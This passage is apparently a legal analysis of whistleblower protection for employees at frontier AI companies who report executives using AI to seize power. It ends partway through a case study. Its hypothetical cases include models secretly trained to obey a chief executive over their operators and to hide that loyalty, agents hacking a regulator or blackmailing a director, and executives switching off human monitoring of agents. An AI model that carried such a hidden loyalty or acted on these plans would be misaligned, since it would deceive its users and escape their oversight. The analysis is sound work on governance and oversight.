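A chief executive who sends agents into a competitor's network has clearly broken the hacking laws. Misusing the company's own systems is a harder case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the federal hacking statute does not cover someone who uses access they already have for an improper purpose, so a chief executive with full access to the company's best model does not violate that statute by asking the model how to outmaneuver the board. California's hacking statute is broader. It covers someone who knowingly alters data or software without permission, which could include training a secret loyalty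 into a model. But it exempts acts reasonably necessary to a person's work, so the outcome would depend on what the executive had authority to do, as it often does on the danger ground.

A report that the danger ground does not cover can still be protected if the conduct it describes is extortion, such as an agent blackmailing a company director to win a board vote. The blackmail may be a crime, though not necessarily a federal one. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), a man threatened to expose a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended an investment. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't extortion under the federal statute, because a recommendation is not property that one person can obtain from another. A director's vote looks similar. California defines extortion more broadly, as obtaining property "or other consideration", which includes anything of value. A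 decisive vote on who runs a company could qualify. California law also covers threats that obtain an official act from a public official.

Whether surveillance is unlawful depends on whose communications the leaders are reading. A company can usually search work email on its own systems, especially if it has told staff that it may do so. An employee may find it sinister that agents are sorting that email for signs of disloyalty, but it may well be legal. It is more likely to be illegal for agents to break into a director's personal account.

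Seditious conspiracy is the crime closest to an attempted coup, but it has two elements that an AI-enabled plan might lack. First, it requires "two or more persons", and an AI agent isn't a person in law, so an executive who directs ten thousand agents and confides in no other human has probably not conspired with anyone. Second, it requires force. Armed drones around a federal building would qualify, but it's uncertain whether a cyberattack that disables a military network would, so an employee who reports a planned cyberattack would be safer also relying on the hacking statutes. A leader who gains control through persuasion, appointments and lawful contracts does not commit seditious conspiracy, however much power they gain.

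### Deception that gains power but no property

Secretly taking control of a company is not necessarily wire fraud. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1343, covers schemes to obtain "money or property" by deception, which does not include schemes to obtain only power. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), when it unanimously overturned the fraud convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed traffic lanes to a bridge to punish a mayor and had invented a traffic study as cover. The officials had lied and abused their positions, but the Court held that their scheme did not aim to obtain money or property.

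A chief executive who lies to the board to keep control of the company's agents could raise the same defense. The employee's case is better if the lie also obtains something worth money, such as shares, a bonus or the computers for an unauthorized training run. An employee who knows about both the power grab and the financial gain should report both, even if the financial gain seems less alarming.

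A secret loyalty in a model that the company sells is easier to fit under an ordinary law. Business and Professions Code section 17200 prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. If the company tells customers that its model serves only them, but the model was trained to favor an executive, the statement is likely to deceive them. Under section 17200, the statement does not have to concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework, although it would have to on the transparency ground.

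Section 17200 is much less useful if the model never leaves the company, because no customer has been misled. The employee could argue instead that training a company's internal agents to serve one person is in itself an "unfair" practice. A court would probably resist that argument, because if "unfair" covered any abuse of corporate power, section 1102.5 would protect nearly every complaint about management, rather than only reports of violations of law.

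### Duties that may not come from a statute

Many power grabs betray the company, to which directors and officers owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. A chief executive who secretly trains the company's models to serve only the chief executive has almost certainly breached the duty of loyalty. Whether section 1102.5 protects a report of that breach may depend on where the duty comes from.

California sets out directors' duties in section 309 of its Corporations Code, so a director of a California corporation who breaches them arguably violates a state statute. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, leaves the same duties mostly to its courts. Judge-made law isn't a "statute, rule or regulation" in the ordinary sense. The employee could reply that a "rule" can include a rule of case law, but section 1102.5 refers to a "local, state, or federal rule or regulation",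 which sounds like a rule adopted by a public body.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, on the Attorney General's hotline, further weakens the employee's argument. It lists "violations of fiduciary responsibility" separately from violations of statutes, rules or regulations. Section 1102.5 omits fiduciary violations, and a court could reasonably infer that the omission was deliberate. The employee's best response is that the state is unlikely to invite calls that could get callers fired, but to accept it a court would have to add words to the statute.

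An employee has a better argument if the company is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A Delaware statute, section 365, requires the directors of these corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Section 1102.5 refers to "state" statutes without limiting them to California's. If the directors, without considering the public benefit, approved a secret plan to give the chief executive permanent command of every model, an employee could report that as a violation of section 365. The argument is weaker if the board did weigh those interests, because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance them.

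Breaking a company's charter, bylaws or contracts does not usually violate a statute. An executive who ignores a bylaw requiring board approval of major projects has broken a private rule, and an employee who reports only that has weak protection. Forging the board's approval, however, could violate a statute. It is unclear whether a California court would treat stock-exchange rules as "federal" rules, since the exchange is private but a federal agency oversees its rules.

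### Promises to an attorney general

OpenAI's agreements of October 2025 show that a promise to the state is not always a law. OpenAI's nonprofit parent signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) on a restructuring that would create a for-profit public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit. A day later, Delaware's Attorney General issued a formal statement that she did not object (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI had originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

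The commitments directly affect who holds power. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* reports that only the nonprofit may appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. The company must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and the Delaware Attorney General must receive advance notice of any major change in governance. Executives who secretly took away the nonprofit's power to remove directors would break the kind of commitment that should stop a power grab.

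An employee who reported that OpenAI had broken one of these commitments might still not be protected. The employee could argue that breaking them is noncompliance with a state rule, because a state official set them as conditions for not opposing the restructuring. The company would answer, probably correctly, that a rule applies generally and that a public agency adopts it through a formal process, while a memorandum is an agreement between two parties.

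The employee should therefore look for the law underlying the promise. The attorneys general could negotiate the agreement because state law gives them authority over charitable assets. If the company's leaders moved research from the nonprofit to a business owned by one of them, the employee could report a diversion of charitable assets and cite the agreement as evidence of what the leaders had promised.

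A gradual loss of nonprofit control is harder to report. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* describes experts and advocates who considered the nonprofit's control nominal and saw many ways the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. If they are right, leaders could make that control meaningless while keeping every formal promise, and an employee would have no broken law or agreement to report.

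Willfully disobeying a court order is a crime under section 166 of California's Penal Code, so an employee can report it under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The state's suit asks for an injunction against OpenAI. If a court grants one that requires human monitoring of certain agents, an employee who sees executives switch off that monitoring would have a much firmer basis for a report than if the executives had only violated a memorandum.

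### Securities law and the companies now listed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, at 18 U.S.C. 1514A, gives additional federal protection to employees of companies with listed shares, companies that must file public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and subsidiaries included in those companies' accounts. It protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, of violations of SEC rules, and of violations of federal law on fraud against shareholders. Employees may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or someone in the company with authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation normally has 180 days to complain to the US Department of Labor.

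Anthropic's employees gained this protection recently. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and that SpaceX went public in June. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years.

OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company would not list this year. Its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list next year, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). OpenAI's employees probably can't yet rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, because a confidential draft filing doesn't bring a company under it.

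Employees of frontier AI companies can use the Dodd-Frank Act, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6, which protects people who report securities violations by private as well as listed companies. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, and the SEC's rules require that report to be in writing. An OpenAI employee who tells only a manager that executives are deceiving investors would therefore have no Dodd-Frank claim if the company retaliated, though section 1102.5 would probably protect the report.

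Securities law helps the employee only if someone has misled investors, and leaders can concentrate power openly. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, while a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either. Investors could learn this before buying shares, so an employee who reported that the founders hold too much power would not be reporting fraud.

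A secret change to such a structure could be fraud. Suppose a company tells investors that an independent trust chooses most of its directors, but its chief executive has a hidden agreement with the trustees to appoint only loyal candidates. That statement would be misleading, and probably material, because it concerns who can remove the company's management. An employee who had seen the agreement could report it without having to show any danger to public safety. If the company had told investors nothing about the trustees' independence, the case would be weaker, since the main antifraud rule covers lies and half-truths but not pure silence.

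### Abuse of authority on a federal contract

Two federal statutes on government contractors come closest to describing a power grab. 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers most other federal contractors. Both protect employees who report "an abuse of authority" relating to a federal contract or grant. They define abuse of authority as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or with successful performance of the contract.

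Suppose an AI company delivers a logistics model to the Army, and a government-sales manager learns that in an emergency the model will follow orders from the company's chief executive over those from Army officers. That behavior is hard to reconcile with successful performance of the contract. The manager is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, but the contractor statutes protect employees whatever their job. The definition does not limit "authority" to the government's authority, though the company might argue that it does, and a contractor's executive can exercise authority over how the company performs the contract.

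These statutes also protect reports of gross mismanagement of a contract, violations of law related to a contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger does not have to meet SB 53's thresholds, so an employee could report a risk to ten people. The text of the statutes does not require the danger to arise from the contract either, although a court might hesitate to protect a contractor's staff who report dangers unconnected with its government work.

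An employee may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the federal official who oversees the contract, or a person in the company responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who faces retaliation must first complain to the agency's inspector general and can go to court if the agency refuses relief or takes too long. The statutes largely exclude work for intelligence agencies, where other rules apply to contractors and secrecy would make a hidden loyalty especially hard to detect.

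Early warnings remain a weakness, because a worker who sees only the first signs of a plan may struggle to show a specific danger, as the existing test requires. An abuse of authority is easier to show early, because the hidden instruction is inconsistent with the contract before it endangers anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considered how the US government might run its own project to build human-level AI. She recommended broadening the danger test in the 2013 defense law that shaped these statutes, so that the test covers a reasonable belief that disclosure would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

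If the company charges the federal government for a model while hiding whom the model is loyal to, it may also violate the False Claims Act, which forbids knowingly submitting false claims for federal money. The Act protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop such claims (31 U.S.C. 3730(h)). It could therefore protect an outside red-teamer whom neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers, if the deception was important to the government's decision to pay.

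None of these contract-based protections applies if the leaders use their models only against their own board or commercial customers. The contractor statutes might still protect a report of a danger to the public, but not a report of the abuse itself.

### Dismissal against public policy

California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, but the California Supreme Court created an exception in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980). Gordon Tameny, a sales representative, alleged that the oil company fired him after 15 years because he refused to help fix gasoline prices. The court allowed him to sue for a tort, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on the employment contract. A plaintiff who wins such a claim can therefore recover punitive damages in serious cases.

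The court's later decisions set four conditions for the policy that a dismissal violates. The policy must rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. It must benefit the public and not only a private party. It must also be fundamental, and it must have been well established when the dismissal happened. Laws against bribery, hacking and seizing power by force should easily meet these conditions.

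A Tameny claim can go further than section 1102.5 because the public policy behind it may come from a constitution. California's constitution protects privacy even against private companies, so an engineer dismissed for refusing to build profiles of a chief executive's critics might rely on that right even if no statute clearly forbade the work. A Tameny claim also has no fixed list of people to whom an employee may report. However, courts have mostly protected reports to employers and public authorities, so it would be risky to assume that a report to the press qualifies.

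The public-benefit requirement could defeat a claim based on a report about a struggle inside the company. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), an employee told his employer that his new supervisor was under investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The California Supreme Court rejected his public-policy claim because the information served only the employer's private interest. A company could make the same argument about an employee who warned the board that the chief executive was trying to escape its control.

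The employee would respond by citing *Collier v. Superior Court* (1991), in which an appeals court allowed a claim by a worker who had told managers about suspected bribery and kickbacks by colleagues. Those crimes harmed the public as well as the company. A report that the chief executive is using hacked messages to defeat the board should be closer to *Collier*, while a report of mere disloyalty to shareholders looks more like *Foley*.

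An employee whom SB 53 does not cover might still bring a Tameny claim, arguing that the statute establishes a public policy in favor of reporting catastrophic dangers. *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994) makes that argument difficult. California's age-discrimination statute exempted small employers, and the California Supreme Court refused to let a small employer's worker base a Tameny claim on the statute's policy. A court could likewise refuse to extend SB 53's protection for reporting dangers to employees the Legislature left out.

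The claim mainly covers dismissal, including pressure so severe that a reasonable person would have to resign. If the chief executive moves an engineer who has made a report to another team, the claim generally doesn't help, although section 1102.5 can. A dismissed engineer also can't use the claim to sue the chief executive personally, because only the employer is liable. The company, and so its shareholders, would pay the damages even if the chief executive ordered the dismissal to hide a plan against them.

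## How an early, mixed or mistaken report is judged

An employee who discovers a covert plan will usually see only part of it and may misunderstand that part. All three grounds allow for this, because the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a danger or a violation.

The employee must actually hold the belief, and a reasonable person who knew the same facts must be able to hold it. The California Supreme Court called this a requirement of "objective reasonableness" in its opinion on section 1102.5, *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (Liu, 2023). SB 53 and section 1102.5 both contain the words "reasonable cause to believe", so a court would probably apply the same requirement to SB 53.

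To use a large developer's anonymous internal channel, an employee needs only "good faith", meaning a sincere belief, even if the evidence is thin. But LawAI warns that sincerity alone doesn't support a retaliation claim under SB 53.

The Ninth Circuit's *Veto v. the Boeing Company* (2026) applied both standards to one employee. Christopher Veto complained eight times in writing and about six times in person that he could smell marijuana at work. Boeing investigated each complaint and found nothing. Veto had never seen anyone use or possess the drug, and fourteen people who worked near the colleague he suspected had given no sign of sharing his suspicion. The court held that no jury could find his belief reasonable under section 1102.5. He also lost under a workplace-safety law that requires only good faith, because his complaints were mainly about moving his desk or working remotely and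 didn't express a concern about safety. The decision is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent.

A company could cite *Veto* against an engineer who keeps reporting a training run after the security team has cleared it. The weight of that clearance should depend on who gave it and what they examined. If the chief executive's own staff cleared the chief executive's project without opening the training data, their finding is weak evidence of what the data contains, and the engineer should point that out in the second report. A lack of support from colleagues also means less when only four people know about the project than when anyone in the office could have noticed the smell.

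### Mistakes about the law

In *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce* (December 2025), a California appeals court protected an employee who had misunderstood the law. Manuel Contreras accused his employer of violating the state's Equal Pay Act because coworkers doing similar work earned more. The Act covers only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and his involved none of these. According to the National Law Review, a jury had awarded him more than $182,000, but the trial judge overturned the whistleblower part of the verdict because Contreras had misread the Act.

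The appeals court restored it. Contreras had relied on the Labor Commissioner's published answers to common questions, several of which left out the limit to protected groups, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A deputy labor commissioner had also told him there was a potential violation. In a passage quoted by the training company Fair Measures, the judges said they read the document differently, but that "a lay person with no formal legal training" could easily make the same mistake.

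The court's limit, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, is that an employee can't rely on a law that doesn't exist and must point to "some legal foundation" for the suspicion. An engineer who reports that "California bans AI companies from concentrating power" is relying on a nonexistent law. But one who believes that five linked attacks count as a "single incident" under SB 53 may be wrong, yet still has a real definition to point to, which doesn't say what an "incident" is.

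A company's notice of rights could help the employee, as the Labor Commissioner's answers helped Contreras. If the company tells staff in the notice that they may report "serious misuse of our models", a court should be more forgiving of an engineer who takes that to include a secret plan against the board. It would probably be less forgiving of the company's policy lawyer who read it the same way. The engineer can expect less leeway than the lawyer on technical questions, such as whether a model could shut down a power grid.

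The report doesn't have to prove every part of a legal claim either. In *Kirkpatrick v. City of Oakland*, the court rejected the city's argument that the information an employee disclosed had to contain all the elements of the violation she suspected. An employee who reports a suspected bribe therefore doesn't need to have seen the money paid, but does need some factual reason to think someone offered it.

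### An unexplained run, a short access list and a message

Suppose an engineer responsible for protecting model weights finds a large training run with no stated purpose. Only four people, including the chief executive, have access to it. The chief executive wrote to one of the others, "This is about keeping control."

These clues justify asking questions, but they probably don't give the engineer reasonable cause on any ground. The run could be a confidential product, and companies restrict access to valuable models for good reasons. "Keeping control" could mean keeping control of the company, but it could also mean keeping control of the model, which is what a safety team is supposed to do. More clues of the same kind, such as a bigger computing budget or a second vague message, wouldn't help much. The engineer needs a fact that connects the clues to something the law names:

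| Ground | Fact that could supply reasonable cause | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The training data teaches the model to obey the chief executive over its operators and to hide this, and a power company will start using the model next month to run its grid | A way for the model to evade its user's control, and a foreseeable disaster in the near future |
| Transparency | The company's published framework requires two approvals for every training run, and the approval record for this one is blank | A specific rule and evidence that someone broke it |
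| General-law | A log shows agents from the project opening a director's personal email account without permission | Conduct that hacking laws prohibit |

The fact needed for the transparency ground is probably the easiest to find. The engineer only has to compare a record with a published rule, without knowing what the model is for or interpreting the message. If the approvals later turn up in another system that the engineer had no reason to know about, the belief was still reasonable. The belief would be harder to defend if the engineer knew about the other system and didn't check it.

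The danger ground requires much more. Data that favors the chief executive may show a secret loyalty, but without the planned use in the power grid, it doesn't show a risk of mass casualties. The engineer could still report the data on another ground if, for example, the company had promised customers that the model served only them.

Asking whether something is legal may not count as reporting it. The California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012) held that efforts to find out whether a practice breaks the law are not protected disclosures, and *Kolla's* didn't address that point. If the engineer emails the legal department to ask, "Are we allowed to do this?", the company may argue that the engineer made no protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 might still protect the engineer as someone who "may disclose" a violation. It would be safer to write: "The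 approval record for this run is blank. I believe that violates our framework. Please investigate."

An engineer who has only the three clues should talk to an independent lawyer before using the internal channel. Searching systems without permission for more evidence could break the law and would give the company a separate reason to dismiss the engineer.

### Reports that mix a violation with a wider warning

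A report about a power grab will often contain both an allegation and an opinion about how the company is run. An engineer might write that the chief executive skipped a required approval, and then warn at length that nobody can hold the chief executive to account. The allegation is protected if the engineer had reasonable cause for it. The warning probably isn't protected, but including it doesn't remove the allegation's protection.

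*Mize-Kurzman* is the best authority on this. Pamela Mize-Kurzman, a college dean, told her superiors that several policies were illegal, including one that let students register while they still owed fees. The college removed her from her post. At trial, the judge told the jury that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" were not protected disclosures, and the jury found for the college. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, partly because that instruction was wrong. An employee who reports a policy she reasonably believes is unlawful is protected even if she also calls it unwise. The legal experts at trial had disagreed about whether the fee policy was lawful, but that didn't defeat her claim.

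Consistent with this, *Kolla's* excludes from protection disclosures that involve "only" disagreements over matters such as policy choices and discretionary decisions. That exclusion covers a report that complains solely about the chief executive's influence, but not one that also identifies a violation.

*Mize-Kurzman* also held that the employee's motive is irrelevant. This helps employees in a struggle over control of a company, where an employee who reports may support a rival executive or have just missed a promotion. The company can use a grudge to challenge the employee's credibility, but it doesn't make a well-supported belief unreasonable.

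In *Kolla's*, the California Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's ruling that telling people what they already knew was not a disclosure. Justice Liu explained that protecting only the first known report would discourage employees from confirming what a colleague had said. If one engineer has reported the blank approval record, a second can be protected for reporting the same record and adding the suspicious training data. Employees who each know part of what happened can therefore build the case together, although each still needs reasonable cause for what they report.

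An employer may also argue that a covered employee's report is unprotected because reporting risks is part of the job. Section 1102.5 rules this out by protecting a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53 has no such wording, but the argument should still fail. SB 53 protects only people who are responsible for these risks, so excluding reports made as part of that work would leave very little for it to protect.

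### Who has to prove what

The employee must show that the protected report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the company's action against them, but it doesn't have to be the main reason. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that this test governs claims under section 1102.5 and that the employee doesn't have to prove the company's stated reason was false. SB 53 sets out nearly the same test.

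Timing can help to prove the connection between the report and the dismissal, especially if the person who ordered the dismissal had just learned of the report. An employee who reported anonymously must also show that the company knew or suspected who had sent the report. Signing the report makes this easier to prove, but it reveals the employee's identity.

The company must then meet the heavier standard of clear and convincing evidence. In California, this means it must show a high probability that it would have done the same thing for "legitimate, independent reasons". If jurors find it probable, but not highly probable, that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway, the engineer should win.

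Employers can meet this standard. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), a county employee sued after losing her job. SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial* reports that the California Court of Appeal applied the *Lawson* test and still ruled for the county. A frontier developer would have a strong defense if it had documented serious misconduct before the report, or if the engineer had also sent confidential files to a journalist.

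A mixed report makes this stage harder to predict. The company might admit that it fired the engineer over the report, but say it did so because of the nine pages accusing the chief executive of plotting a takeover. The engineer would reply that a reason taken from the same document isn't "independent" of the protected allegation. That is a good argument, but no reported decision appears to apply it to SB 53, and a jury might accept that the accusations alone had made it impossible to work together.

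### How to organize the report

The engineer can reduce this risk by putting the protected allegation in a separate document that states the facts, the rule and the belief that the company broke the law. It might read: "Training run 118 began on 4 March. Section 3 of our published framework, version 2.1, requires two approvals. The approval record is blank. I believe the company has violated the Act." The engineer should also explain how they learned each fact and mark which statements are inferences.

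If the same facts support more than one ground, the engineer should give each ground its own paragraph. In a paragraph on danger, the engineer would explain who could be hurt, how and how soon. In a paragraph on a violation of another law, the engineer would describe the conduct, even if they can't name the statute. They should send the document only to recipients the relevant section covers.

The employee can put the wider warning about power in a second document or leave it out. Leaving it out is safer for the employee but may hide why the missing approvals matter, and an investigator who sees only a blank record might treat it as a clerical error. The employee can still give the context in neutral terms by stating that the chief executive is one of four people with access and quoting the message in full, without using the word "coup", which would give an investigator nothing more to check.

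### What a successful employee can recover

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises that covered employees can seek damages, court orders and attorney's fees. SB 53 expressly provides for court orders and fees. It refers to a civil action but doesn't list damages such as lost pay, so an employee who also has a claim under section 1102.5 or for wrongful dismissal has reason to bring that claim too.

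A court order may be the most valuable remedy while the case is pending. Under SB 53, a court "shall" issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. Such an order could return the engineer to work long before a trial. A temporary order doesn't prevent the company from disciplining the engineer for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

Under the 2023 amendments, the civil penalty of up to $10,000 for violating section 1102.5 goes to the employee. Both that penalty and an award like the one Contreras received would be small sums to a leading AI company. They might also be small to the engineer, if being dismissed means losing unvested shares worth millions.

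### What an unprotected employee risks

Suppose the engineer learns that the four people are using the model to win over shareholders and choose loyal managers. They break no law or company rule and put nobody in danger. The engineer sends the Attorney General a report with the training code attached.

The company can probably dismiss the engineer, sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement and ask a court to stop further disclosures. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't cancel the agreement for other reports. Gray and Noveroske, writing for companies' general counsel in January 2026, recommend revising these agreements so covered employees can report safety incidents "without restriction". A company that adopted that wording could give its staff broader permission than the statute requires. But a lawful campaign for shareholders'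 votes wouldn't be a safety incident under that wording either.

The engineer could also face a trade-secret claim over the training code. A federal court can order someone who unlawfully disclosed a secret to pay for the company's losses, and can add as much as twice that amount if the disclosure was willful and malicious. If the company left the required notice about whistleblower immunity out of an employee's contract, it can't recover that extra amount or its attorney's fees from that employee.

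The immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) applies only to disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It could protect the engineer who takes the three ambiguous clues to a lawyer, because it doesn't mention reasonable cause. It also covers contractors. But it doesn't cover a report that the leaders are entrenching themselves lawfully, even if the report is accurate.

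There is a similar gap when an employee reports a danger. SB 53 can protect the report even if nobody has broken a law, but the federal immunity applies only if the employee suspects a violation. The employee could argue that a trade-secret suit is retaliation under SB 53, but a state statute can't override a federal claim. It would be safer to describe the danger without attaching code or other technical secrets.

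The word "solely" could also cause trouble for a mixed report. If the engineer uses the same secret files to support both an alleged violation and a general warning about power, the company could argue that reporting a violation wasn't the only purpose. The engineer should attach only the material needed to support the allegation, and keep trade secrets out of the wider warning.

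## Seven cases, and the reports that no ground protects

The results below assume that the company is a large frontier developer in California, the employee has reasonable cause to believe the facts described, and the report goes to the California Attorney General, who may receive it on any of the three grounds. Each case starts with a covered employee, a security engineer who guards model weights, and then turns to the chief executive's assistant, who can use only the general-law ground. All the cases are invented except Case 6, which is based on changes in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

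### Case 1: a secret loyalty in the next model

A chief executive orders a training run that makes the company's next model secretly favor the chief executive over its users. The company's published frontier AI framework requires the security team's written approval for any change to unreleased weights, but nobody asked for it.

That rule protects both employees, because the company has failed to comply with its own framework. The engineer can report this on the transparency ground and the assistant on the general-law ground. The chief executive may claim the authority to approve any change, but the rule gives that power to the security team. The danger ground is only arguable, since it depends on where and how soon the company will use the model.

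Both employees could lose their protection if the rule appeared only in a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They would then have to make the much harder argument that the training run violated California's hacking statute by altering data without permission. An employee at OpenAI would also have to check which document contains the rule. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the Act and notes that this document overlaps with the separate Preparedness Framework.

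The Act requires a framework to cover both unauthorized modification and unauthorized transfer of unreleased weights. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists insiders among the threats its security must address, and describes encryption, access controls and monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer", but it doesn't mention modification. An xAI engineer who saw someone alter the weights could argue that this omission breaches the Act. The company could plausibly reply that access controls also stop people from altering a model, so the dispute would probably depend on its internal access rules.

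Under SB 53, an unauthorized change to weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes harm. Anthropic (2026) has proposed counting any change that is unauthorized, deliberate and malicious. This proposal would cover this case before the change caused any harm, provided the chief executive lacked the authority to order it.

### Case 2: the strongest model, kept for politics

Two executives lock everyone else out of the company's best model. They use thousands of copies of it to work out which officials to court, what bills to propose and which arguments will persuade each legislator. The company reports its lobbying as the law requires. It has also completed the review required by its framework before extensive internal use. The reviewers checked for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and sent Cal OES a summary.

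Neither employee is protected. The engineer's covered status doesn't help, because nobody is in physical danger and the company has followed its framework. It is also legal to lobby with better advice than anyone else has.

Forethought warns that exclusive access to advanced AI could help leaders remove checks on their power, such as by finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. It acknowledges that some of this misuse differs from lawful lobbying only in degree and may not be visible until many sessions are viewed together. It therefore recommends that companies log how people use their models and review the logs later, taking each user's role into account. An employee who does that review may be the first to see what the two executives are planning, but has no more protection than anyone else if the plan is lawful.

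The result would change if the executives had skipped the review, even if their political plan were the same. The engineer could then report a breach of the framework on the transparency ground, and the assistant could report it on the general-law ground.

### Case 3: agents sent into a regulator's network

A company leader orders AI agents to break into a state energy regulator's network and alter the evidence in an investigation of the company. The network connects to systems that control the power grid. The attack would probably destroy $400 million of electrical equipment, with little risk of mass casualties.

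Breaking into the network is a crime regardless of the damage, so the general-law ground protects the assistant who sees the order in the leader's email as strongly as it protects the engineer.

The amount matters only on the danger ground. A $400 million loss is too small for protection on this ground, but $1.2 billion is large enough, and a damaged grid endangers the public. Even then, protection is only arguable. A human ordered the attack, so the engineer's case depends on whether the leader then left the agents alone for weeks or approved each step. An arguable second ground is still worth having if the engineer attaches technical files, because section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets.

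The transparency ground is arguable as well. In its framework, xAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for cyber offence and that it monitors "production deployments". A leader at a company with the same commitments might breach the commitment on refusals by using a version of the model that never refuses. The monitoring commitment doesn't clearly apply to agents that run only inside the company.

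If the regulator had hired the company to test its defenses and agreed to the intrusion, there would be no crime to report. An employee who could not have known about that agreement might still have had reasonable cause.

### Case 4: weapons help for use against a government

Leaders use a model to design a new pathogen. They plan to threaten a government with it unless officials drop a regulation, and they discuss the threat in writing.

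The engineer's claim on the danger ground is strongest in this case. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon even if humans direct every step, and the possible casualties are far above the threshold. The general-law ground protects both employees because federal law (18 U.S.C. 175) makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt, threaten or conspire to do so.

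The transparency ground again depends on how the company describes its safeguards. xAI says its "most basic safeguard" is to train and instruct its "publicly deployed models" to decline requests that show clear criminal intent. Leaders who used an unreleased model wouldn't necessarily breach that commitment. In the same document, xAI also says that its models apply heightened safeguards when a prompt shows intent to develop weapons of mass destruction. That sentence isn't limited to public models, so it is the better one for an employee to quote.

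The written threat is essential evidence. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few guardrails. Safety staff may ask such a model about weapons to measure what it knows, so a transcript of an approved test can look just like a transcript of a plot. If there were no threat and the employees knew the conversation was part of an approved test, none of the grounds would protect a report about it.

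### Case 5: a loyal model inside federal agencies

Executives and several federal officials agree to place a model in some agencies. Under the contract, the model will follow "authorized senior leadership". They have privately agreed that that phrase means two of the officials and the company's chief executive, and the company has trained the model to follow those three. Other officials at the agencies don't know this.

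All three grounds are arguable. On the danger ground, the company would cite the exclusion for lawful federal activity, but the agencies never agreed to obey the chief executive. The engineer must also show a risk of harm on the required scale, which is possible if the model directs air traffic but not if it sorts job applications. The transparency ground applies if the company made a false statement about catastrophic risk or broke its framework's rules on training. On the general-law ground, both employees could report a false statement to a federal agency, but the company would argue that the phrase "authorized senior leadership" is too vague to be false.

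The federal contractor statutes protect reports of an abuse of authority, so they may help both employees more than any of the three grounds.

SB 53 has an exception for federal contracts with which it "strictly conflicts", and that exception could matter here. Suppose the contract forbids the company's staff to discuss the model with state officials. The company could argue that this term suspends SB 53's ban on gag rules, and with it the engineer's protection. The engineer would have a good reply, at least about retaliation, because the company can keep the contract secret without dismissing anyone, so the conflict isn't strict. The exception applies only to SB 53, so it doesn't affect section 1102.5. If the details are classified, however, California law can't authorize either employee to send them to the state's Attorney General. The employee would have to report to someone cleared to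 see the details, such as an agency's inspector general.

If the contract instead openly named the three people the model obeys, and officials with the power to approve that term did so lawfully, probably none of the grounds would apply. Forethought imagines an open version of this plan, in which a president demands that AI systems across the executive branch prioritize presidential directives, and the courts allow it.

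### Case 6: a chatbot tuned to its owner's politics

Grok answers questions on X, the social network that is now part of xAI. Its political answers changed repeatedly in 2025, apparently for several reasons.

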